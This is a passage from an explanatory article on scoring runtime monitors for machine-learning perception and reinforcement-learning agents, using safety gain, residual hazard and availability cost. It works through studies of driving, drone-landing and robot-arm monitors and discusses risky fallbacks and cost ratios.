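| Internal activity | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.26 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.32 |
| Reject every image | 0.202 | 0 | 0.798 | 0.34 |

The model was wrong on about 447 images. Together, the three monitors rejected about 215 of these, along with 688 images on which the model was right. Compared with the internal monitor alone, they caught 57 more errors per 1,000 images and made 245 more needless rejections, or 4.3 per extra error caught. Rejecting every remaining image as well would add 4.6 needless rejections per extra error caught. Using all three monitors is therefore the best option in the table only if an error is between 4.3 and 4.6 times as bad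 as a needless rejection, a range so narrow that it could be due to rounding. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) applied the same measures to a monitor for a car's object detector. The monitor learns readable rules about when the detector is unreliable, based on weather, road type, time of day and image quality. The paper compared it with three standard classifiers and a random monitor. One test counted every missed object, and another counted only misses that could cause a collision with a stopped car ahead.

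| Monitor, dangerous misses only | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Rule-based (new) | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

According to the abstract, the new monitor increases safety more than its competitors while maintaining availability. It did have the lowest availability cost, but it caught none of the dangerous misses, and it had the lowest safety gain in the test that counted every missed object. Salvi and colleagues explain that there was little safety to gain because the detector was already restricted to conditions in which it works reliably. That explanation is hard to accept for the test of all missed objects, where the detector still made errors on about 40% of the images.

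The other monitors don't look much better. The neural network caught about 85% of the dangerous misses, but it also rejected 77% of the harmless images. The comparison uses only about a dozen dangerous images, judging by the size of the validation set. Safety gain plus residual hazard should be the same for every monitor, but the sum ranges from 0.0038 to 0.0057, so the monitors may not all have been scored on the same images.

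### Testing the agent, monitor and fallback together

A tester who counts caught errors assumes that every alarm prevents harm and causes none. Checking this assumption requires testing the whole system. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes simulator studies that run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the accidents avoided and the unnecessary interventions.

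Guerin and colleagues scored a monitor by the consequences of its alarms in a simulated car that brakes when it detects a pedestrian. The monitor stopped the car if the image contrast was too low or if detected objects appeared too suddenly to be plausible. They ran one scenario 53 times with different image faults and scored the monitor in two ways.

| What they scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
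|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors, image by image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three quarters of the errors with few false alarms when scored image by image, giving an F1 of 0.75. On the road, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. Much of the difference comes from the fallback, which stopped the car for good at the first alarm, so a false alarm early in a run lost all the remaining driving time. A car that could drive on after a check would lose less time.

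For a reinforcement learning agent, the mission return can be the agent's reward, as long as the tester records harm separately. LunarLander's reward, for example, reflects both crashes and landing quality, so a monitor that prevents crashes by abandoning many landings could leave the average reward unchanged. The tester runs each episode twice from the same random seed, once with the agent alone and once with the monitor and fallback active. The tester needs to keep the results for faulty and clean episodes separate, and can then weight them by the expected base rate.

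Suppose 1,000 such pairs give these invented results:

| | No crash with monitor | Crash with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **No crash without monitor** | 985 | 3 |
| **Crash without monitor** | 8 | 4 |

The monitor prevented eight crashes, but the fallback caused three. The safety gain is therefore five crashes per 1,000 episodes, and the residual hazard is seven. This is weak evidence that the monitor improves safety, because if it made no difference, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would happen about 23% of the time.

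Running the fallback with a perfect alarm, which goes off at the onset of each fault, is also useful because it gives the best result that any monitor could achieve by detecting faults with that fallback. In the robot-arm study by Haider and colleagues, preventing most of the accidents with the moving box required a better fallback, not a better monitor. Random alarms at the same rate as the monitor's are another useful comparison, because stopping a machine often enough will prevent some accidents by chance.

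### When the fallback is risky

Guerin and colleagues also tested a drone that has lost its position and must land in a city. A vision model proposes landing zones, and a monitor rejects any zone that seems to contain a road or a building. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when scored on its rejection of unsafe zones, but only 0.108 when scored on the safety of the place where the drone landed. The second figure was sometimes negative because the monitor had rejected a good zone and no better one was left.

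A simple calculation shows when a risky fallback makes a monitor harmful. Let $a$ be the probability of an accident if the agent carries on through a fault, and $b$ the probability of an accident when the fallback takes over. If the agent never has accidents under normal conditions, alarms reduce accidents only when

$$\text{precision} > \frac{b}{a}.$$

Suppose half of all unhandled faults end in an accident, and the fallback causes an accident in 5% of its uses. Precision must then exceed 10% for alarms to prevent more accidents than they cause. At a base rate of 0.1%, 100,000 episodes contain 100 faults, which lead to 50 accidents without a monitor. Monitor B reduces this to about 28. Monitor A catches more faults, but its 4,995 false alarms cause about 250 accidents, and the total rises to about 259. With a riskier fallback, the base rate affects safety as well as convenience.

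### When the costs are hard to state

One objection to this approach is that nobody knows how to weigh an accident against a needless stop. An accident may injure someone, and people disagree about how many needless stops are worth accepting to prevent it. The right weighting also depends on the machine, so researchers can't apply one weighting to a general benchmark. Guerin and colleagues accept this limit and say that their results apply only to a particular model in a particular setting.

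F1 doesn't avoid the problem, since it has its own cost ratio. It is better to report results over a range of ratios. When Van Calster and colleagues discussed with clinicians from several countries what risk of cancer justifies surgery, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%, which is equivalent to accepting from 19 down to 1.5 unnecessary operations per cancer treated. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or on no one across that whole range, so the clinicians didn't have to agree on a threshold to conclude that it was useful.

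Operators may also find the question easier if the tester asks how many extra false alarms they would accept to catch one more fault, because they can answer without putting a price on an accident. At a base rate of 0.1%, choosing monitor A over monitor B means accepting about 163 extra false alarms for each extra fault caught. B is therefore the right choice for an operator who would accept up to 50, and A for one who would accept up to 1,000.

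Sometimes the plausible range includes values that favor each monitor. If the base rate is between 0.1% and 1% and a miss is between 50 and 500 times as bad as a false alarm, either A or B could be better. More test episodes wouldn't show which, because the monitors' two rates are already known. The operator would learn more from a better estimate of how often faults occur or how much damage they do.
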